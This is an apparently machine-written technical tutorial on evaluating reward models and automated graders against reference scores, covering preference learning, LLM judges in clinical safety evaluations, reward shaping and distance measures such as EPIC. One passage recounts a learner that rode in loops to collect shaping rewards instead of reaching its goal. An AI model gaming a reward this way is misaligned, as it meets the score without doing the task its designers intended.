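# Measuring agreement between learned reward models and reference graders on model outputs

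## Reward models, graders and references

A reward model is a program, learned from data, that gives an AI system's output a numerical score, with a higher score meaning a better output. Developers use reward models to train language models and to pick one answer out of several. "Grader" is a broader term for anything automated that scores or labels an AI system's outputs, including reward models, classifiers that sort outputs into fixed categories, and language models that follow written instructions. Graders are fast and cheap, but their scores can be trusted only to the extent that they agree with a reference, which is a better and more expensive set of scores, usually from human experts. Most of the theory of measuring that agreement comes from reinforcement learning, while many of the people who now need it work with free-form text.

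OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update to GPT-5, describes a typical evaluation setup. An automated grader scored the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and psychiatrists and psychologists rated a few hundred responses in each area.

| Area | Grader: compliant responses, August GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant responses that this implies | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, GPT-4o → updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' sample |
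|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% | 507 |

The grader's much larger improvements can't be compared directly with the clinicians', because the grader compared the update with an earlier GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The announcement also contains no figure for how often grader and clinician reached the same verdict on the same response. Clinicians reached the same conclusion as each other in 71–77% of cases, so a grader that matched any one clinician three times in four would be doing about as well as a second clinician. These numbers are not enough to decide whether the grader can stand in for the clinicians at the next update, and scoring more conversations with the grader alone would not help.

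### How a reward model learns from preferences

People find it hard to give a response a score of 7.3 and easier to say which of two responses is better. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs. For each prompt x the data hold two responses, one "chosen" and one "rejected", and the training procedure looks for a scoring rule r that makes those choices probable. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it in the standard form:

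P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

If the two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. For this pair, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the response with score 2, and 1.31 if the person chose the other.

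The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and the same loss, as 2 and 1. This training doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt, so a score of 5 for a poem may not mean the same as a score of 5 for a medical answer. This is a problem for someone who sets a single pass mark for all prompts, but not for someone who only compares answers to the same prompt.

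### Language models as graders

A language model can be prompted to grade outputs without any preference data. The developer writes the criteria into a prompt, adds the response under review and reads the label or score the model returns. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) built graders of this kind for chatbot replies to people with psychosis. They wrote 16 messages in the voice of a person with delusions or hallucinations and collected replies from four chatbots. The graders answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies, including whether it validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. The graders were three models that had written none of the replies, since language models tend to favour their own text.

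To build the reference, two people independently answered all 448 questions, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level). They then reviewed their disagreements and settled on a joint answer for each. Against those joint answers, the three models reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The questions and replies were the same for all three, so the choice of underlying model made the difference between a grader close to human agreement and one well short of it.

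### What can serve as a reference

Expert labels are the obvious reference where the judgement takes training, and crowd votes are another option. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 pairwise votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. It also uses tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Labels from these tasks don't depend on taste, but they cover only what a program can check.

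In simulated environments, the designer may have written the true reward function, so a learned reward model can be compared with it directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest training a reward model on a large human dataset and using it as the ground truth when testing reward models trained on less data. A reward model can therefore be tested in one study and serve as the reference in another.

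A reference is a set of scores that someone has chosen to trust, and a different choice can make the same grader look strict instead of lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had raters judge whether the model's reply handled the missing information appropriately. On 50 replies, with the model's identity hidden, one independent clinician rated 52% appropriate and another rated 70% appropriate. Four language-model judges rated between 66% and 84% appropriate. All four judges are lenient compared with the first clinician, but at least one is slightly strict compared with the second.

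### The minimum of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. At each step the system is in a *state* and takes an *action*; the environment then moves it to a new state, and this move is a *transition*. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to the step from state s to state s′ by action a. A *discount* γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the discounted sum over the whole sequence:

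return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

A *policy* gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest possible expected return. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and the transition adds it to the conversation. Researchers often simplify this by treating the whole response as a single action, so the policy gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt.

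Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, but the designer has to supply the reward. A mistake in the reward affects everything the policy learns. For this purpose, a reward function's values matter only as a means of ranking policies.

### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The simplest way to compare two reward functions, measuring the size of their difference, can be badly misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC*. If R gives three responses the scores 1, 2 and 3, then 100R ranks them in the same order, yet the Euclidean distance between the two functions is about 370. The distance between 0.001R and −0.001R is only about 0.0075, even though they rank the responses in opposite orders. In tasks with many steps, reward functions can also differ by potential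 shaping, which alters the reward at every step but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes differences in scale and potential shaping before comparing the functions.

Another option is to check the learned reward on a fixed set of test outputs. Skalse and colleagues object that a good result holds only for outputs like those in the set, and that a policy trained on the reward will come to produce different ones. This objection is serious for training, but much weaker when the grader only labels a set of outputs that nobody will optimise against it.

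The older way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method*, where a rollout is a recorded run of the policy. It tests what people ultimately care about, but it can reject a good reward or accept a bad one.

A *false positive* is a bad reward that passes the test. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the trained policy goes to A and the reward passes. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the policy goes to C, the state the user likes least.

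A *false negative* is a good reward that fails because the training went badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen with language models even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. It happens when the responses the policy is likely to produce get very similar scores, which leaves the training objective with almost no gradient. Their lower bound on training time grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. In their experiments, training on a learned reward model could produce a better policy than training on the ground-truth reward if the learned model spread the scores further apart. A rollout test would then have ranked the ground-truth reward below the learned one.

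The other difficulty is cost. Frick and colleagues, who ran the full procedure for nine reward models, call it "prohibitively expensive". They sampled 128,000 responses from one small language model, had each reward model pick winners and losers among them, trained a new version of the language model on each reward model's picks, and collected 12,190 human votes over six days. Four of the nine versions finished slightly below the original language model, though within the margin of error. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether those four reward models were bad or the training method suited them badly, and this is the main reason for wanting to compare reward functions directly.

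### Three uses of a grader

How much a given disagreement matters depends on what the grader is for.

In *training*, the policy changes in whatever direction raises its score, so the grader has to be right about outputs that did not exist when it was tested, including outputs that score well because of the grader's mistakes. The scale of the scores also matters. Training usually subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting away from the starting model, and multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. So R and 100R can produce different policies unless they are rescaled first, even though they rank all outputs the same way.

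*Picking the best of several responses*, or best-of-N sampling, is less demanding of the grader. The policy generates N responses to a prompt without being updated, and the user gets the one the grader ranks highest. Only the ranking of responses to the same prompt matters, and mostly the ranking near the top.

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-N selection and in training. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the result of using the model to choose the best of 16 responses. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark separated the weak reward models from the decent ones, but above a middling score the trained policies were mostly about equally good. The exceptions were some top-scoring reward models that produced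 much worse policies because they had been built from a different family of language models than the policy. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for choosing a reward model for best-of-N, but rather poor evidence for choosing one for PPO.

When a grader is used for *reporting a rate of bad behaviour*, it matters whether its errors cancel. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, lists safety scores by category for the August and October versions of the model. The score for harassment and threats rose from 0.653 to 0.706, and the one for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. A grader that misses 40 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones agrees with the reference 92% of the time and reports the true rate of 10%. A grader that misses 40 and wrongly flags none agrees more often, 96% of the time, but reports a rate of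 6%, which is too low.

Graders' errors commonly lean in one direction. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI safety institutes, found that its language-model judge often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge's labels differed from human labels most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. Graders can also be too harsh. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation of a grader for suicide risk, the most common disagreement was over responses that clinicians rated best practice and the grader rated highly harmful.

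### The order of the work

The first step is to decide what the grader will be used for, because every later choice depends on it. OpenAI's grader, for example, might be used to report a compliance rate for each new version, in which case it needs to measure the change in that rate from one version to the next accurately.

The evaluator must next decide which differences in scores to ignore. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which output best-of-N selects, but it can badly distort a pass rate that uses a single pass mark for all prompts.

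The outputs chosen for both the grader and the reference to score should resemble those the grader will score in use. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, one language-model judge passed a statistical test for replacing an expert when the answers were written by people, but failed the same test when they were written by language models. A team that tested the judge only on human answers would have missed this failure.

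It makes sense to compute a distance or an agreement rate only after making these choices. The last step is to test the result by using the grader for its real purpose on a small scale, running the reference alongside it, and checking whether the measured agreement predicted what happened.

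## Deciding which differences between two graders to ignore

Two graders can give different scores to every output and still lead to the same behaviour, so an evaluator has to decide which differences matter before measuring how large they are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats two reward functions as the same if both yield what the evaluator wants to get from them, such as the same optimal policy.

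Some differences also have no effect on the training data. Suppose people compare complete runs of a task and choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind does not determine how the reward is spread over the steps of a run. Two reward models trained on the same choices can therefore fit them equally well while disagreeing at almost every step. A comparison that counted these differences as disagreement would reject good reward models.

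### Positive scaling and potential shaping

Gleave and colleagues count two reward functions R_A and R_B as equivalent if there is a positive number λ and a bounded function Φ such that, for every step from state s to state s′ by action a:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor λ multiplies every return by the same positive number, so it can't change which of two policies has the higher return. The function Φ, called the *potential*, gives a number to each state. The last two terms of the equation are *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the state entered at each step and subtracts the potential of the state left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed shaping as a safe way to give hints to a learner. If states near the goal have a high potential, the learner gets some reward for progress long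 before it reaches the goal.

The relation is symmetric, because dividing by λ and using the potential −Φ/λ turns R_B back into R_A. It groups all reward functions into sets of equivalent ones. Canonicalisation, the first step in computing a distance, picks one member of each set.

A rule that ignores potential shaping also covers adding a constant to every reward, as long as the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every state, shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at each step. In general, a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to each reward.

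### Why shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Shaping adds this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope to:

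γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ^T is about 0.00003 after 100 steps. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state, and a policy can't influence where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with conservative forces such as gravity, where the energy needed to move an object depends on where it starts and ends, not on the route.

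Shaping can change individual rewards a lot, as in this small example. From the start, a system can go through state X, with rewards of 0 and then 10, or through state Y, with rewards of 5 and then 0. Both routes end in a resting state with no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the return is 9 through X and 5 through Y. Now apply shaping with a potential of 2 at the start, −20 at X, 30 at Y and 0 in the resting state. The rewards through X become −20 and then 30, for a return of 7. The rewards through Y become 30 and then −30, for a return of 3. The first reward is now much higher through Y, but both returns have fallen by exactly 2, so X is still better by 4.

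### Why no other addition is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that shaping is the only kind of addition that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. As Gleave and colleagues state the result, for any other addition there is some reward function and some environment in which no policy is optimal both before and after the addition.

The proof relies on the fact that an addition that is not shaping must give different totals, say 3 and 1, on two paths from the same starting state. We can then construct an environment where the only choice is between these two paths and the original reward is higher by 1 on the second. The addition is higher by 2 on the first, so including it changes the optimal choice from the second path to the first.

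The classic problem with added rewards is that a learner can collect them by moving in loops. Suppose a designer gives a learner 1 point for every metre it moves towards a goal and deducts nothing when it moves away. The learner can then ride in circles and collect points on every lap. In one early experiment, a learner that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal did more or less this. A potential prevents it, because moving away deducts the points that moving closer added. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting, which is that the additions around any closed loop must sum to zero.

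A weakness of the original proof is that it allows for environments where any state can follow any other. Evaluators usually know more than that, for example that a robot in a building can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge mostly doesn't make further additions harmless. Their version of the theorem only requires that, wherever two different next states are possible, there could be separate actions leading to them. If someone knows that the robot moves between neighbouring squares but doesn't know where the walls are, shaping is still the only harmless addition.

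### What changes when the environment is known

An evaluator who knows the exact probability of every next state can ignore one more kind of difference. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 0.8 and to state Y with probability 0.2. One reward function pays 1 for reaching X and 6 for reaching Y, and another pays 2 in either case. The expected reward is 2 under both, so no policy's expected return depends on which of them is in use. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the random next state. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by it if, for every state s and action a:

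E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

The rewards for impossible steps can take any value at all, since they have no weight in the expectation.

Ignoring redistribution is safe only if the reward function will stay in the environment where the evaluator compared it. Suppose a third reward function gives 70 for X and −270 for Y, which also averages to 2. If the probabilities then change to 0.5 each, the three functions have expected rewards of 3.5, 2 and −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the true reward will produce them in the new environment while matching the true reward perfectly in the old one.

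While a chatbot is writing a response, each word it chooses is added to the text with no element of chance, so only the rewards for impossible steps can be redistributed. The user's reply does involve chance, so a reward function that scores whole conversations could look correct with one population of users and be badly wrong with another.

### Same optimal policy or same order of all policies

Positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the order of all policies from best to worst, not just the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues had left open whether any other change does so. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in a given environment with a given discount, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the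 other.

The harder half of this theorem is proving that only positive scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the order of policies. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights measure how often the policy takes each step, with later steps counting for less. Averaging the weights of two policies gives the weights of a third policy. If two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, including those formed by averaging, then the expected return under one must be a positive multiple of the expected return under the other, plus a constant. Subtracting that multiple of the second reward function from the first leaves a reward that gives every policy the same expected return, and only shaping and redistribution can produce such a reward.

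A looser standard requires only that the two graders have the same optimal policies. In the earlier example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, a learned grader can meet this standard but not the stricter one. The table gives scores for the three outcomes and the expected scores of four policies under a reference grader and two learned graders.

| Policy | Reference (A 3, B 2, C 0) | Grader P (A 3, B 0, C 2) | Grader Q (A 3, B 1, C 0) |
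|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

"Always A" is optimal under the reference and both graders. Grader P has learned the order A, C, B, so it ranks "always C" above "always B". Grader Q ranks the three outcomes correctly but places the gamble between A and C above a certain B, whereas the reference places B higher.

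This kind of disagreement is normal. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the environment has a single state and only two actions, there are always reward functions with the same optimal policies but different orderings. They also show that the looser standard allows one to choose a new value for each state and then set the rewards freely, as long as the best actions exactly reach that value and all other actions fall short of it. The shortfall can be any size, so a disastrous action might lose 0.1 and a slightly clumsy one 100.

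The looser standard is enough only if training finds an optimal policy and the best outcome remains reachable. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning is often not guaranteed to find one, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order. This seems clearly right for language-model training, which stops well short of the optimum and uses the reward function to choose between imperfect policies.

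For best-of-N selection, however, the stricter standard is stricter than necessary. If none of the N responses is an A, grader P will choose a C over a B, which is a mistake. Grader Q will never make a mistake, because it ranks the responses correctly.

Grader Q's error matters when an action has an uncertain outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the error also changes the optimal policy. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a positive reward. If that reward is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If it is 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who never makes a mistake when comparing outcomes will prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result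 to losing, so you can't tell from any number of these answers whether the risk is worth taking. Noisy answers are more informative here if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, because the frequency of "wrong" choices then shows how close two outcomes are in value.

Both standards allow too much difference in scale when training includes a penalty or bonus of fixed size, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Skalse and colleagues study policies trained to maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. Scaling the reward changes these policies, although shaping and redistribution do not. An evaluator who plans to train with such a penalty should either fix λ at 1 or rescale the grader before using it.

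### Where a run ends

The proof that shaping is harmless assumes that runs never end. If a run stops at step T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the return, and the policy can influence which state the run stops in. Without a further condition, shaping can therefore change how policies rank.

Take the reference scores in the table, 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and suppose that each outcome ends the run after one undiscounted step. Let the potential be 0 at the start, −3 at A, 0 at B and 4 at C. The shaped scores are then 0, 2 and 4, so the worst outcome becomes the best. Shaping can turn any scoring into any other in the same way, by setting the potential of each final state to the new score minus the old one. Every grader would then be equivalent to every other, and a distance that ignored shaping would be zero between any two. Text has this problem because each complete response is its own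 final state.

In an undiscounted task, the remedy is to require the potential to be the same in all final states. The leftover term is then the same for every run from a given start, so it cannot change how those runs rank. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the potential to be 0 in every final state. Without discounting, the two conditions are equivalent, because adding a constant to the potential in every state does not change the shaping.

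With discounting, giving every final state the same potential is not enough if runs can have different lengths. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every final state has a potential of 10. That potential adds 9 to the return of a one-step run but only 5.9 to that of a five-step run, so the shaping favours short runs. The mathematics of endless runs avoids this by treating the end as a resting state that the system never leaves. Shaping subtracts (1 − γ)Φ at each step there, and after discounting, these subtractions exactly cancel what the system gained on arrival. A program that stops counting when the run stops leaves them out. Setting the potential to 0 in all final states makes the two calculations agree.

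Constant additions need the same care. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which a system loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, with no discounting. If 2 is added to every step, the system gains 1 point per step instead, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot reveal this change, because both totals rise by the same amount. A reward model trained on such comparisons might therefore favor either reaching the goal or avoiding it. In their experiments on small grid worlds where runs could end at different times, the usual way of learning from preferences did very badly until they added a correction. A grader that scores a response word by word can have the same problem, because adding 0.1 per word rewards longer responses.

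If we treat the whole response as a single action and set the potential to 0 at the end, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀), which is constant for each prompt. This per-prompt shift is the one that matters when comparing graders of complete text responses.

### What is lost by ignoring shaping

Shaping does not change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how quickly a system finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with Q-values (running estimates of the return from each action in each state) set by the potential. Shaping is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about which states are good, which can speed up learning or slow it down.

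The best guess is the highest return that the system can achieve from each state. In the example with the two routes, this is 9 at the start, 10 at X and 0 at Y. Using these values as the potential gives the step to X a shaped reward of 0 and the step to Y a shaped reward of −4, because choosing Y lowers the total return by 4. The learner can then find the best route by looking one step ahead. The earlier potential, with −20 at X and 30 at Y, gives 30 for a first step in the wrong direction and −20 for one in the right direction, so the learner has to discover the second step before it can correct the mistake.

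A comparison that ignores shaping puts these two reward functions at a distance of zero. That is correct as a measure of what they reward, but it would be a poor basis for predicting which one produces the better policy on a fixed training budget. To predict that, an evaluator needs to compare the rewards as the learner will receive them, with the shaping included, and preferably run a short training test with each.

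## Computing a distance that ignores reward shaping

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions in two steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same regardless of shaping. The second computes the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. Neither step involves training a policy.

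### Removing the shaping

The canonical form of a reward function R is:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters describe one particular step. S and S′ are random states drawn independently from the same distribution, A is a random action drawn from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws.

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every step out of state s, so it also lowers the average reward for those steps by Φ(s). The formula subtracts this average from the reward, which cancels the potential Φ(s). The potential of the next state, s′, cancels in much the same way.

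| Part of the formula | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²E[Φ(S′)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γE[Φ(S)] − γ²E[Φ(S′)] |

The right-hand column sums to zero if S and S′ have the same distribution. Otherwise, it sums to γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which is the same for every step and so doesn't affect the correlation computed next.

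Canonicalisation is itself a kind of shaping. If Ψ(s) is the average reward for leaving s, the formula adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) and a constant to the original reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Shaping cancels out no matter which distributions the evaluator picks for S and A, but the choice affects how much error one wrong reward can cause. Suppose the reward for one step, from state x to x′ by action u, is wrong by λ. Gleave and colleagues prove that this changes the canonicalising adjustment to any step's reward by at most λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With 100 equally likely states, 10 equally likely actions and γ = 0.5, the change is at most about a thousandth of λ. They therefore recommend broad distributions.

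### Comparing the canonical forms

The transitions on which to compare the two canonical forms come from a *coverage distribution*, such as the steps that a policy takes when it acts at random. The evaluator computes both canonical rewards for each transition and then the linear correlation ρ between the two lists. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between them:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying one list by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged, so differences in scale don't affect the distance. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Because of the square root, a distance that looks moderate can correspond to a high correlation. For example, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.22 to about 0.9.

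EPIC is a *pseudometric*, which means that it behaves like an ordinary distance except that it can be zero between two different reward functions. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the reference takes a lot of resources to run. Suppose a team builds a stand-in that takes fewer resources and finds that it is 0.05 from the reference. Any reward model within 0.10 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the reference over the same coverage distribution, and the team doesn't need to consult the reference again.

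EPIC can also distinguish reward functions that produce the same trained policy. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If the agent sometimes slips sideways, the best policy under Cliff is to accept a penalty of 1 and walk along a different row, away from a square with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27, even though the coverage distribution contains no slips. The rollout method could have missed this difference in a grid without slipping.

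### A worked example

An example environment has two states, 0 and 1, and a single action that can lead from either state to itself or to the other. The discount γ is 0.5. The reward is 1 for entering state 1 and 0 for entering state 0. Shaping this reward with the potential function Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2 adds 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step. All the distributions are uniform.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
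|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71, so the Pearson distance between them is √((1 − 0.71)/2), or about 0.38. On its own, this distance would suggest that the two disagree noticeably.

To canonicalise the original reward, we need the average reward for leaving each state and the overall average. All of these are 0.5. For the step 0 → 1, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For the other three steps, the canonical reward is also the original minus 0.5.

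For the shaped reward, the average for leaving state 0 is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the average for leaving state 1 is (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, and the overall average is 0. The four canonical rewards are:

- 0 → 0: 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0 = −0.5
- 0 → 1: 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5
- 1 → 0: −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0 = −0.5
- 1 → 1: 0 + 0.5 × (−1) − (−1) − 0 = 0.5

Both canonical forms are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

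Canonicalising the original reward just subtracted a constant, because that reward depends only on the state entered. For two such reward functions, EPIC is the Pearson distance between the raw scores. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predicting rewards in unfamiliar tasks, uses this shortcut. It computes the distance between predicted and true rewards along each recorded run and averages over the runs. The shortcut fails if either reward function also depends on the state just left, as the shaped reward in the example does.

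### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small grid, a program can go through every combination of states and actions. In anything larger, it has to estimate the averages from samples. The procedure of Gleave and colleagues is as follows:

1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw N_M pairs (x, u) of a state x and an action u.
3. For each transition, average R(s′, u, x) over all the pairs and average R(s, u, x) over all the pairs. The estimated canonical reward is R(s, a, s′), plus γ times the average for s′, minus the average for s.
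4. Do the same for the other reward function and compute the Pearson distance between the two lists.

The procedure leaves out γE[R(S, A, S′)] because it is the same for every transition. The number of evaluations grows with N_V × N_M. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 of each, or about a billion combinations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of reward functions that a system revises over several rounds, uses only 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the averages.

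Shaping matters when testing whether a new training method has improved a reward model. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC distance to compare reward models built from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with the true rewards before and after fine-tuning. The distance was lower after fine-tuning in every environment. Better policies alone would have been weaker evidence of improvement, because they could have come from shaping that made the reward easier to learn from.

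The procedure calls both reward functions on arbitrary combinations of states, such as a state from one run followed by a state from another. A program can score any such combination, but a file of expert scores covers only what the experts scored. An evaluator with human labels therefore needs either a substitute grader that can score any combination or a method that handles missing scores.

### Two simpler methods

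Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler methods. One, *episode return correlation* (ERC), computes the return of each recorded run under both reward functions, then takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. This is attractive because a policy maximises returns. If all runs start in the same state and never end, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every return, which leaves the Pearson distance unchanged.

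The method fails if runs start in different states. Suppose two runs start in state X and two in state Y, and each pair has returns of 1 and 2. With a potential of 0 at X and 10 at Y, the shaped returns are 1, 2, −9 and −8. Their correlation with the original returns is 0.10, so the distance is 0.67 even though the two reward functions are equivalent. Larger potentials can make the distance between two reward functions almost anything between 0 and 1.

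Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in endless runs, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of expected returns if and only if the runs have the same distribution of starting states. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares only runs that meet this condition. A person ranks the runs, or probability distributions over them, and a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) measures how well the reward function reproduces the ranking.

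For example, suppose a reward function gives a safe drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward function on that pair. The coefficient needs no reference reward function, but it ignores the size of differences in return. In a study, 11 practitioners picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient.

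The other method in the comparison, *nearest point in the equivalence class* (NPEC), searches all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward function for the one closest to the other reward function. The search adjusts only one of the two, because adjusting both could shrink them towards zero and make any two reward functions look alike. The distance is the remaining gap divided by the gap that an all-zero reward would leave, which keeps the true distance between 0 and 1.

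The search is the weak point because it may stop before finding the closest version. It uses gradient descent to fit a scale, a constant and a neural network for the potential. The estimate divides one imperfect result by another, so it can be too high or too low. With two simulated robots, the estimate often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.

The PointMass test shows both failures. A point accelerates left or right along a line and must reach the origin. One reward function gives a reward of 1 when the point is within 0.05 of the origin, and the other adds shaping based on the distance. The two functions are equivalent, and the EPIC distance between them was less than 0.001. The ERC distance was 0.56 because starting positions were random. The NPEC distance was 0.58.

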